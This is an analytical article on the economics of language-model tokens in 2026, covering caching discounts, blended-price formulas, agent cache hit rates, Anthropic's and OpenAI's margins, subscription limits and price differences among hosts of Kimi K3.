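| Model | Fresh input | Cache read | Cache read as a share of fresh input |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (April 2026) | $0.14 | $0.0028 | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | 2.5% |
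| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | 5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | 5% |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $0.30 | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $1.00 | 10% |

Differences in design could explain part of the range, because some models store far less per token than others. But the read price is evidently a commercial decision too. Anthropic charges the same for cache reads on Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, although fresh input costs twice as much on Fable.

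### Why agents read mostly cached text

The model keeps no memory between requests, so a program has to resend the whole conversation to continue it. This happens very often with agents, in which a model works on a task by calling tools such as a file search or a test run. After each call, the program adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and takes 50 steps. Each step adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 200 and a tool returns the rest. Over the session, the program sends 2.95 million input tokens, but only 108,000 of them are new, so 96% can come from the cache. The model writes 10,000 tokens, so there are 295 input tokens for every output token. At Opus 5.5's prices, the session costs about $12 without caching and $1.31 with it, including the fee for writing to the cache.

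In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The models received 54.9 billion input tokens and wrote 187 million, a ratio of 294 to one. The hit rate, the share of input tokens read from the cache, was 95.7%.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, studied a much larger sample, 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot's coding agent from one week in June 2026. A typical request had 68,000 input tokens and 247 output tokens, not counting hidden reasoning. Vaughan (2026) reports in *87% Agent, 13% Human* that 48% of the input was conversation history, 28% was tool calls and their results, and the rest was standing instructions.

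In the Copilot data, the cache hit rate averaged 90% while the agent worked on its own, but it fell to 55% when a person sent the next message and to 8% after a switch to another model. Agents also lose the cache when they summarize a conversation that has grown too long, because the summary is new text. This happened in only 7.8% of sessions, but those sessions accounted for 44% of all tokens.

Most of the misses in Zhu and colleagues' data also happened while the agent was waiting for a person, who often took longer to read and type than the cache lasted. Misses made the providers process 3.8 times as many tokens as new text did. Without any misses, the hit rate would have been about 99%.

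Hit rates depend on the provider as well as the customer. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many companies, publishes the average input price that customers pay. In late 2026, several companies sold Kimi K3 at identical list prices of $3 per million tokens for fresh input and 30 cents for cache reads. OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* shows that customers of one company had a hit rate of 94.6% and paid an average of 45 cents per million input tokens. Customers of another had a hit rate of 29.1% and paid $2.22, though that company handled very little traffic. Some of the gap may come from differences between customers, but routing also affects hit rates. A provider can send a request to a machine that has no cache of the conversation, and OpenRouter can switch companies partway through.

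In a post quoted by Willison (2026), an Anthropic engineer who works on Claude Code says the team designed the whole program around caching and declares an incident when the cache hit rate falls too far.

### The blended price

A single price per million tokens has to reflect how much input there is for each output token and how much of it comes from the cache:

> blended price = [ r × ( h × cache-read price + (1 − h) × fresh-input price ) + output price ] ÷ (r + 1)

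Wickham (2026), in *How much do tokens really cost?*, takes r = 20 input tokens per output token and a hit rate of h = 95% as typical for coding agents. Kimi K3 costs $0.30 per million cached input tokens, $3 per million uncached input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The average input price is therefore 0.95 × $0.30 + 0.05 × $3, or $0.435 per million tokens. At that price, 20 million input tokens and one million output tokens cost $23.70 in total, or $1.13 per million tokens.

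The formula also closely matches a real bill. Dubach, in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, reports a project with 13.64 million input tokens, 12.95 million of them cached, and 82,307 output tokens. At Kimi K3's list prices, the formula gives $7.19, and the actual charge was $7.18.

### Kimi K3 against Claude Opus 5.5

Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens for fresh input, $20 for output and 20 cents for cache reads. On Wickham's mix, its blended price is $1.32, and Kimi K3 is about 15% cheaper. But in a long session with 200 input tokens per output token and a 99% cache hit rate, Opus 5.5 is cheaper, at about 34 cents per million tokens compared with 40 cents for Kimi K3.

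These comparisons assume that both models need the same number of tokens for the same work, which is rarely true. They also leave out Anthropic's fee for cache writes. An agent caches nearly all of its new input for the next step, so that input usually costs $5 per million tokens instead of $4. The last column of the table includes the fee, and the middle row applies each model's prices to the tokens in Dubach's project.

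| Mix | Kimi K3 | Opus 5.5 without write fee | Opus 5.5 with write fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 input tokens per output token, 95% cached | $1.13 | $1.32 | $1.37 |
| 166 input tokens per output token, 95% cached (Dubach) | $0.52 | $0.51 | $0.56 |
| 200 input tokens per output token, 99% cached | $0.40 | $0.34 | $0.35 |

Kimi K3 is $1 cheaper per million fresh input tokens and $5 cheaper per million output tokens, while Opus 5.5 is 10 cents cheaper per million cached tokens. Leaving out the write fee, Opus 5.5 therefore wins when

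> r × ( 0.10 × h − 1.00 × (1 − h) ) > 5

At a cache hit rate of 99%, Opus 5.5 needs about 56 input tokens per output token to match Kimi K3's cost, and at 95% it needs about 111. Below 91%, Opus 5.5 costs more however long the conversation gets. With the cache write fee included, the gap on fresh input grows to $2 and the minimum hit rate rises to just over 95%. That is about the rate in Zhu and colleagues' sessions, where the two models would have cost almost the same, at 47 cents per million tokens. At the same list prices, Opus 5.5 could therefore be cheaper for a developer who answers the agent promptly, and Kimi K3 for one who takes long breaks.

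### How much the Fable price cut saved

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the company kept the prices of $10 for input and $50 for output but cut the price of cache reads by 75%. This lowered the price of cache reads from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens. Woolf concluded that the cut made the model 70 to 75% cheaper to use for coding agents, since cache reads were 96 to 99% of spending.

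A 75% cut in the cost of one item lowers the total by 75% of that item's share. To save 70%, a customer must have been spending 93% of the total on cache reads, and to save 75%, all of it. Woolf's conclusion therefore follows from his premise, but the premise is hard to reconcile with Fable 5's prices. Fresh input cost ten times as much as cached input, and output cost 50 times as much as cached input. Even if every input token came from the cache, a customer would need 700 input tokens per output token for cache reads to reach 93% of the total. If 99.5% of input tokens came from the cache, the customer would need about 2,400 per output token, and below 99.3% no ratio would be high enough.

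Woolf may have confused the share of tokens with the share of cost. In Zhu and colleagues' sessions, cache reads were 95% of tokens but 59.5% of the cost, at prices before the cut. Most of those prices had the same proportions as Fable 5's, so a customer with similar usage would have saved about 45%.

| Workload | Share of spending on cache reads before the cut | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 20 input tokens per output token, 95% cached | 24% | 18% |
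| Artificial Analysis' benchmark tasks | 36% | 27% |
| Sessions recorded by Zhu and colleagues | 60% | 45% |
| 200 input tokens per output token, 99% cached | 74% | 55% |
| Needed for Woolf's figure | 93–100% | 70–75% |

The benchmark row comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), which found that the cut took about $1.40 off a cost of $5.16 per task. Anthropic's estimate was also far below Woolf's. According to TechSpot, the company expected savings of about 25% on typical work and up to 45% on work that relies heavily on agents. Fable 5.1 still cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 on the benchmark, because it wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens.

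### How price comparisons treat cached tokens

An older copy of Artificial Analysis's methodology shows that it used to calculate its blended price from three input tokens per output token, with no caching. By that measure, Kimi K3 costs $6 per million tokens and Opus 5.5 costs $8. The current mix of seven cache reads, two fresh input tokens and one output token lowers these prices to $2.31 and $2.94. With nine input tokens per output token and a cache hit rate of 78%, this mix gives output far more weight than a coding session does. It may suit other uses better, such as answering questions about a document.

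Other published figures leave out caching. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) calculates the cost of an agent task from 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens, with a single price for all input. At Opus 5.5's rates, one attempt would cost 48 cents. If 90% of the input came from the cache, the attempt would cost about 27 cents, excluding any fee for writing to the cache.

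The omission is larger in Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), which estimates what each provider earns through OpenRouter. For Moonshot's own Kimi K3 service, Vantage lists a hit rate of 94.3%, an average input price of 44 cents and 36 input tokens per output token. But it calculates a blended price of $3.33, because it applies the list price of $3 to all input. With the 44 cents that customers paid on average, the blended price would be about 83 cents. Vantage's estimate of Moonshot's revenue from the model, $112,600, is therefore probably about four times too high.

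Cost per task avoids an assumed mix but still depends on the cache hit rate, which is hard to measure from a single benchmark run because cache performance can vary from day to day. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* therefore combines the token counts with ongoing measurements of each model's typical hit rate. Since November 2026, the firm has taken these measurements from multi-step agent tasks that it runs every six hours. It counts hits as a share of the input that could have come from the cache, whereas Zhu and colleagues count them as a share of all input, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Because the firm keeps updating the hit rates, a model's position on the cost chart can change when its provider's cache starts to work better or worse, even if the model and its list prices stay the same.

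## Subsidies, margins and the gap between price and cost

Critics of AI companies often say that investors subsidize the technology and that prices will jump when the money runs out. "Subsidize" can mean that a company sells tokens for less than it costs to serve them, that its prices cover serving the model but not training it, or that it loses money on one product, such as a monthly subscription, and makes it up on another.

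A company that sells below serving cost loses money on every token, so it eventually has to raise prices, cut costs or stop. A company whose revenue covers serving but not training can keep selling its existing models at the same price, but it needs outside money to build new ones. If profits from one product cover losses on another, the company as a whole can be profitable, and only customers of the subsidized product have reason to expect a price rise.

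### What Anthropic's accounts show

Company accounts are the best evidence. Anthropic published its own on 26 October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, and added third-quarter results in an amended version a week later.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.286 billion in revenue and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) points out that this spending includes the training of new models. Serving customers therefore cost at most 55 cents per dollar of revenue, so Anthropic's prices were above serving cost on average.

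The same reasoning is inconclusive for earlier years. In early 2025 Anthropic earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on compute, and the accounts do not show how much of that compute was used to serve customers. The investor Tunguz puts Anthropic's gross margin for 2024 at −94%, meaning it spent $1.94 on compute for each dollar of revenue. If that figure excludes training, as gross margins usually do, the company was selling below the cost of serving customers that year.

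The table shows how quickly the position changed during 2026. The revenue and operating results come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and the compute figures come from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) and the research firm Sacra. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
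|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute per dollar of revenue | 72 cents | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

In all three quarters, revenue covered the cost of compute for serving and training. After salaries and all other expenses, Anthropic was close to breaking even. The third-quarter loss includes a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without it, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, in line with the forecast in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026).

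Anthropic's net losses were far larger, at $80.7 billion in the first half and $23.3 billion in the third quarter, but they have little to do with its prices. Most of the loss came from notes that convert into shares, whose cost on paper rose with the company's value. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the nine months, according to Sacra's figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still held $131 billion, so investors' money can have paid for only about $10 billion of its spending so far.

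Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Tully found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of the $630 billion in its main infrastructure contracts. If demand falls short, it will still have to pay for the idle chips.

### Margins of 85% and 44%

Palazzolo put Anthropic's margin at 85% in *The Information* article *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026) had inferred from compute data that the company's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter.

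PitchBook's figure of 44% is what remains if compute takes 56 cents of every dollar of revenue. The prospectus later showed that compute took only 48 cents that quarter, so the same calculation gives 52%. Both calculations include all compute in the cost of sales, even the compute used for training. For this reason, Sacra warns that the ratio of revenue to compute does not establish a gross margin.

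The 85% is consistent with these figures if it subtracts only the cost of the compute used to answer paying customers' requests. In that case, Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion on serving in the first half of the year and $6.5 billion on training, research and other uses. Each dollar of revenue then splits into 15 cents for serving, 40 cents for other compute and 45 cents for everything else. The table compares margins after subtracting different costs.

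| Costs subtracted from revenue | Period | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Serving compute only, if this is the basis of the 85% | First half of 2026 | 85% |
| All compute, as PitchBook estimated it | Second quarter | 44% |
| All compute, from the accounts | Second quarter | 52% |
| All compute, from the accounts | Third quarter | 42% |
| All operating expenses | Second quarter | 8% |
| All operating expenses | Third quarter | −3% |

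Other evidence also points to high serving margins. Tunguz quotes Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, as saying that compute costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and that Anthropic's revenue has reached $50 million per megawatt. This implies a serving margin of 70 to 80%. DeepSeek's theoretical margin in early 2025 was similar, at 84.5%, although DeepSeek assumed that every user paid the full price for R1. The technology analyst Evans (2026) thinks inference clearly has positive gross margins.

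Sales through other companies complicate margin calculations. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) report in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a marketplace kept 20 cents of a customer's dollar and serving cost 15 cents, Anthropic would have 65 cents left, but an analyst who counted the marketplace's share as a selling expense would report a gross margin of 85%.

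Strauss and O'Reilly object that Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays each of the cloud companies or earns through each. These companies also finance Anthropic and sell it computing power. A supplier that owns shares in its customer might accept a low price for chips because it expects to gain from the shares. In that case the customer's accounts would show a healthy margin, and part of the real cost would appear in the supplier's accounts. Without seeing the contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether this happens.

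The terms of compute contracts can make a large difference to margins. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, half of its compute budget, on short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. If long-term contracts had provided the same capacity at half the price, compute would have taken 43 cents of each dollar of revenue instead of 58, with the same models, customers and prices.

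### OpenAI's loss in 2025

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute, and these payments alone exceeded OpenAI's revenue.

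OpenAI's prices in 2025 did not cover all its costs. It is harder to tell whether they covered the cost of serving, because the total also includes training, research and staff. Serving costs exceeded revenue only if they made up more than 38% of the total. OpenAI also answers many requests from free ChatGPT users. An analyst who counts those answers as a serving cost rather than marketing will calculate a lower margin, although paying customers' tokens cost the same to produce either way.

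The figures also describe different periods. In early 2025, Anthropic spent much more on compute than it earned, and its finances improved only when revenue grew roughly fourteenfold within a year. OpenAI's 2025 loss is therefore weak evidence about its prices in late 2026.

### Spreading the cost of training

To decide whether a price covers training, one has to divide the cost of training by the number of tokens the model will sell:

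> full cost per million tokens = serving cost per million tokens + training cost ÷ millions of tokens sold

Suppose a company spends $1 billion to train a model. It sells tokens at an average price of $1 per million and pays 50 cents to serve them. The table shows the result for different lifetime sales. (A quadrillion is a thousand trillion.)

| Tokens sold over the model's life | Training cost per million tokens | Full cost per million tokens | Result per million tokens |
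|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 quadrillion | $2.00 | $2.50 | Loss of $1.50 |
| 1 quadrillion | $1.00 | $1.50 | Loss of $0.50 |
| 2 quadrillion | $0.50 | $1.00 | Breaks even |
| 4 quadrillion | $0.25 | $0.75 | Profit of $0.25 |

At 5.5 trillion tokens a day, the company recovers its training cost in a year. If a rival releases a better model after six months and the customers leave, the company will have lost 50 cents on every million tokens sold. Nobody can know at the time of sale whether the price is below full cost, because that depends on how long the model stays competitive.

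The result also depends on which expenses count as training. Besides the final training run, developers pay for experiments, failed runs and researchers. If these add another $1 billion, the company has to sell four quadrillion tokens to break even.

Annual accounts can make a successful model look like a loss. Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train and brings in $2 billion more than it costs to serve in its first year. If the company spends $3 billion on a successor that same year, it reports a loss of $1 billion. Part of OpenAI's 2025 loss could have arisen this way. Anthropic's 2026 results are stronger evidence that models can be profitable, because its revenue covered the compute for both its current customers and its future models.

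Once a model is trained, the training money is spent whether or not anyone uses the model. If serving costs 50 cents per million tokens, any price above that helps recover the money. Cutting the price from $1 to 75 cents reduces what the company keeps after serving from 50 cents to 25, but the company still comes out ahead if sales more than double and it has enough chips to serve them.

### How SemiAnalysis measured subscriptions

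Individual customers often pay a fixed monthly fee instead of a price per token. The provider limits their usage but does not publish the limits in tokens. SemiAnalysis has measured these limits repeatedly.

In June 2026 the firm ran long coding and agent tasks on several plans until it reached the weekly limits, then priced the tokens at API rates. Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'* reports that a $200 ChatGPT Pro plan yielded about $14,000 worth of tokens a month and the $200 Claude plan about $8,000. People had previously assumed such a plan was worth at most about $2,000.

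The firm described a finer method in October. In *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) treat each plan as a hidden budget of credits. Every combination of model and token type uses credits at its own rate. The customer sees only meters that run from 0 to 100%, one for a five-hour window, one for a week, and sometimes one for a particular model.

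To find the rates, the researchers repeated a prompt that used as much as possible of one token type and as little as possible of the others, and watched how far the meter moved. For example, a short prompt that asks for a very long answer uses almost only output tokens. They also kept prompts below the length at which some models become more expensive.

An invented example shows how to convert a meter reading into a dollar value. Suppose 10 million tokens of fresh input on Claude Opus 5.5 move the weekly meter by five percentage points. The full allowance is then 200 million tokens of fresh input, worth $800 at the API rate of $4 per million. If a billion cache reads move the meter by ten points, the same allowance is 10 billion cache reads, worth $2,000 at 20 cents per million. The plan is therefore worth two and a half times as much when used for rereading cached text as when used for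 fresh input. For this reason, Megalaa and colleagues reject a single dollar value for a plan. The value also depends on the model and the type of work.

By October the ranking had reversed, and Anthropic's subscriptions offered more than five times the value of OpenAI's. OpenAI had halved the allowance of its $200 plan. Lower API prices probably contributed too, because they reduce the calculated value of a plan even if its token allowance stays the same. OpenAI's Sol models cost $30 per million output tokens in July and $10 in November. A plan worth $14,000 would be worth about $2,300 if its token allowance fell by half and token prices fell by two-thirds.

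The limits can also differ between customers who pay the same fee. According to 爱范儿's *Claude偷砍额度被抓包！AI会员正在集体变成鬼秤* (2026), SemiAnalysis ran the same kind of agent work with Opus 5.5 on two $200 Claude accounts on one day in October and concluded that Anthropic was testing different limits on different users.

| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per five-hour window | 1.74 billion | 2.08 billion |
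| Tokens per week | 6.58 billion | 5.27 billion |
| Monthly value at API prices | $11,726 | $9,385 |
| Value as a multiple of the fee | 59 | 47 |

The values come to about 41 cents per million tokens, a typical average for Opus 5.5 when nearly all the input comes from the cache. A subscriber who used the whole allowance of the first account would pay 0.7 cents per million tokens. Charts based on API prices therefore greatly overstate what the heaviest subscribers pay.

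### What heavy users cost

An API price includes the provider's margin, so it is higher than the provider's cost. TechSpot's headline *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026) treats the tokens' value at API prices as OpenAI's cost. The technology site tbreak distinguishes the two and adds that a plan's profitability depends on how much its subscribers use it.

If Anthropic keeps 85% of the API price after serving costs, the tokens used by the account worth $11,726 a month cost it about $1,760. At a margin of 70%, they cost about $3,520. A subscriber who uses the full allowance costs roughly 9 to 18 times the $200 fee. These estimates are rough because they apply one margin to every token type. Most of the tokens used by subscribers who run agents are cache reads, and the margin on those could be quite different.

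CodeSOTA's *The subscription giveaway proves the token margin* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same tests. It argues that no business would give away tokens worth 70 times the price of a plan unless their list price was almost entirely margin. For OpenAI to break even on a customer who used $14,000 worth of tokens for $200, its margin would have to be 98.6%. But a company can break even at a much lower margin if few customers reach the limit. With a margin of 85%, Anthropic would break even on the plan that allows $11,726 worth of tokens if subscribers used an average of 11% of their allowance. With a margin of 70%, it would break even if they used about 6%.

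CodeSOTA also uses DeepSeek's published data to simulate the cost of serving leading models. This simulation is better evidence for high margins than the subscription limits are, but it depends on how similar the closed models are to DeepSeek's.

Using up a $200 plan takes a lot of work. The typical request in the GitHub Copilot data had 68,000 input tokens. To use the weekly allowance of 6.58 billion tokens in 40 hours, someone would have to send one of these requests every 1.5 seconds, which requires several agents running at once. The 43 developers whose sessions Zhu and colleagues collected used an average of 1.3 billion tokens each over the whole study, a fifth of one week's allowance, though the recorded sessions may not include all their work.

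Some people do reach the limits. 爱范儿 quotes customers who complained in October that their allowance ran out soon after they began a normal day's work. The smaller plans have lower limits, and a program that starts many agents by itself can use tokens much faster than a person typing.

### Do API customers pay for subscribers?

Megalaa and colleagues give "rough numbers" for Anthropic, in which subscriptions bring in 10% of revenue but can use over 40% of inference compute. At 40%, all other customers provide 90% of revenue and use 60% of the compute, so they pay six times as much per unit of compute as subscribers do.

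Despite this large difference in price, subscriptions could still cover their own serving cost. If they use 40% of the inference compute and bring in 10% of the revenue, they lose money only when total serving cost exceeds 25% of revenue. At an overall serving margin of 85%, serving all customers would cost 15% of total revenue and serving subscribers would cost 6%, so subscriptions would have a margin of 40%, compared with 90% for other customers. At an overall margin of 70%, serving subscribers would cost 12% of total revenue, more than the 10% they bring in.

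The researchers also estimate that subscriptions lower Anthropic's average revenue per megawatt by about $36 million. Together with the 10% and 40% shares, this implies that Anthropic earns an average of $72 million per megawatt, with subscriptions earning $18 million and everything else earning $108 million. Patel estimates that compute costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, so subscriptions would be slightly profitable to serve. But if they used 50% of the compute, the same calculation would put their revenue at $9 million per megawatt, and Anthropic would lose money on them. The evidence supports the claim that API customers contribute much more to training and other fixed costs, but it is too imprecise to show whether API customers also pay part of the cost of serving subscribers.

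Providers have commercial reasons to keep the plans cheap. Megalaa and colleagues attribute part of the recent growth of OpenAI's Codex to the company repeatedly resetting customers' usage meters early. They say this forced Anthropic several times to withdraw planned cuts to its own usage limits. Subscriptions make up a larger share of revenue at OpenAI than at Anthropic, so generous limits are a greater financial burden for OpenAI.

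Both companies have stopped offering comparable terms to many business customers. Willison writes in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that Anthropic's Enterprise plan once included enough usage for a normal working day. It now costs $20 per employee a month plus API prices for all usage. OpenAI made a similar change in April 2026, when it switched Codex from per-message to token-based charges.

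Anthropic has also restricted the use of individual plans. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that the company gave subscribers a separate monthly credit for other companies' agent programs, such as OpenClaw. These programs can use far more compute than a person typing questions, which undermines the assumption that most subscribers stay well below their limits.

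### Two price cuts

In mid-July 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna cost $6 per million output tokens, according to PitchBook. xAI's Grok 4.5 cost the same, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 cost $4.25. Later that month, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% to $1.20, less than a third of Meta's price.

To keep its markup, OpenAI would have had to cut the cost of serving Luna to a fifth of what it was. Software work raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's throughput on Nvidia's B200 by 70%, but a gain of that size would justify a price cut of only about 41%. Most of the cut to Luna's price therefore probably came out of OpenAI's margin. Competition is a likely motive, since Luna at its old price compared poorly with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

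An 80% cut can still leave the price above serving cost. If Luna's price was 6.5 times its serving cost before the cut, the same as DeepSeek's theoretical ratio in 2025, it would still be 1.3 times the cost afterwards. If it was 4 times the cost, it would fall to 0.8 times, and OpenAI would lose money on every token. OpenAI does not publish Luna's size, so outsiders cannot calculate which ratio is closer to the truth.

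Anthropic's cut was smaller and came with a new model. Claude Opus 5.5 costs 20% less than Opus 5 for both fresh input and output. Anthropic said the price fell because the new model needs less compute. If its markup stayed the same, the serving cost per token also fell by 20%. The price of cache reads fell much further, from 50 cents to 20 cents. This could be because the new model stores less data per token or because Anthropic accepted a lower margin on cached text.

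Even if Anthropic's explanation is correct, the company could have kept the old price and earned more on each token, so lower compute does not automatically lead to a lower price.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. The lower prices explain only about two cents of the ten-cent rise in compute spending per dollar of revenue, and expensive short-term compute reduced Anthropic's margin much more.

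Low Chinese prices may also reflect outside support. Investors have put money into Chinese developers too, and Brookhart and colleagues note that two of them, Zhipu and MiniMax, went public in 2026. State aid could include cheap chips or cheap electricity, though chips would matter more because electricity is a small part of serving cost. Even if DeepSeek's chips had cost $4 an hour in early 2025 instead of the $2 it assumed, R1's list prices would still have been more than three times its serving cost.

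## One open model sold at many prices

Outsiders see only the final price of a closed model, but comparing what hosts charge for the same open-weight model shows how far prices can differ for reasons other than design. Every host downloads the same weights, so the arithmetic per token is the same everywhere. Any price difference has to come from the hosts' chips, software, traffic, contracts or margins.

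Kimi K3 suits this test because many companies sell it. Moonshot AI published the weights in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, so a forward pass takes about 208 billion FLOP per token on any host.

### Twenty-one hosts

In early November, Wickham collected the prices of 21 hosts from OpenRouter. The blended prices assume his mix for coding agents (20 input tokens per output token, 95% cached). All prices are in dollars per million tokens.

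| Host | Fresh input | Cache read | Output | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer | 0.28 | 0.13 | 9.60 | 0.59 |
| Sail Research | 0.22 | 0.11 | 10.72 | 0.62 |
| Relace | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.33 | 0.64 |
| Makora | 0.36 | 0.12 | 12.00 | 0.70 |
| Chutes | 1.85 | 0.18 | 9.50 | 0.71 |
| Decart | 1.95 | 0.20 | 9.75 | 0.73 |
| ParetoAlpha | 1.00 | 0.22 | 11.25 | 0.79 |
| Fireworks | 2.10 | 0.21 | 10.50 | 0.79 |
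| Phala | 2.55 | 0.26 | 12.75 | 0.96 |
| DigitalOcean | 2.55 | 0.26 | 12.95 | 0.97 |
| InferenceNet | 0.23 | 0.20 | 16.50 | 0.97 |
| Morph | 1.42 | 0.40 | 12.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepInfra | 2.85 | 0.28 | 14.25 | 1.07 |
| Moonshot AI, Amazon Bedrock, Baseten, Modal, Parasail, Together | 3.00 | 0.30 | 15.00 | 1.13 |
| Alibaba | 3.45 | 0.34 | 17.25 | 1.30 |
| AkashML | 1.20 | 1.20 | 14.00 | 1.81 |

The highest blended price, AkashML's, is three times the lowest. AkashML is the most expensive only because it gives no discount for cached input, and it would be cheaper than Moonshot if less than 68% of the input came from the cache. Without AkashML, the highest price is 2.2 times the lowest.

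The spread in prices also depends on the mix of fresh input, cached input and output tokens. Relace charges 21 cents for fresh input, a fourteenth of Moonshot's rate. With 20 input tokens per output token and no caching, the blended price would be 64 cents at Relace and $4.11 at Alibaba.

Moonshot and Baseten charge the same rates, but a benchmark task costs an average of $2.37 with Moonshot and $3.44 with Baseten, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Low) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*. The difference is probably due to their different cache hit rates.

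### Do all hosts deliver the same model?

The test fails if cheap hosts secretly sell something other than the model they name. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) checked this for 96 endpoints, each of them one host's service for one of 13 open models. The paper compared each endpoint's one-word answers to 96 questions, such as "Name a sound", with those of 94 known models. Ninety-two endpoints matched the model they claimed to serve. One sold Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, another matched its claimed model with reasoning turned off, and the other two remained unresolved.

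Identical weights can give different results because hosts choose their own settings. In Parikh's test, 11 of 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned before nearly every answer, and three never did. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that some hosts of the open model GLM-5.2 cut off long answers and scored at most half as well as a correctly run reference copy on hard questions. The weakest endpoints wrote about half as many tokens as the reference copy, so they would look cheap per task partly because of their shorter output.

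Providers sometimes serve a model badly by accident. Willison reported in 2025 that Microsoft's service for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored poorly because outdated software ignored the customer's reasoning setting. *Token Arena* (2026) measured the same model at 19 endpoints and reports a gap of 9.5 points between the best and worst on AIME 2025, a mathematics test.

A higher price does not protect buyers from these problems. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models at competing hosts, whose prices for the same model differed by up to 8.8 times. The typical correlation between price and accuracy was only +0.05. One host of Llama 3.3 70B did nearly as well as its rivals on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning, so a single test can miss a serious fault.

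Hosts of Kimi K3 differ little in measured quality. Artificial Analysis runs its own copy of the model on eight B300 chips and scores each host as a percentage of that copy's accuracy on tool use, hard questions and long documents. The table combines Wickham's blended prices with late-November results from Artificial Analysis's *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

| Host | Blended price | Accuracy | Seconds until the answer starts | Failed requests |
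|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makora | $0.70 | 99% | 36 | 0% |
| Fireworks | $0.79 | 97% | 18 | 0% |
| DigitalOcean | $0.97 | 97% | 40 | 0% |
| Amazon Bedrock | $1.13 | 99% | 20 | 0% |
| Baseten | $1.13 | 98% | 18 | 0% |
| Together | $1.13 | 101% | 28 | 0% |
| Modal | $1.13 | 100% | 33 | 0% |
| Parasail | $1.13 | 101% | 34 | 6.1% |
| Moonshot AI | $1.13 | 100% | 48 | 8.8% |

Scores above 100% suggest that a difference of a point or two can be chance, so Makora's discount of nearly 40% brings no visible loss of accuracy. The only two hosts in the table with failed requests charge the full price. The measurements don't include the three cheapest hosts, Wafer, Sail Research and Relace.

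### What else could explain the spread

Speed only partly explains the price differences. He and colleagues found that expensive hosts were usually faster, with a correlation of −0.61 between price and waiting time. But in late November the six Kimi K3 offers with the lowest input prices on OpenRouter ran at 91 to 111 tokens per second. Ten offers at Moonshot's exact rates ran at 36 to 150, and only two of them were faster than 111. Two offers labelled "fast", priced at one and a half times Moonshot's rates, ran at 61 and 74.

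Within a single company, faster service tends to cost more. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*, the host Inco's fast service costs $3.77 per task, compared with $1.88 for its slower one, and generates text more than three times as quickly.

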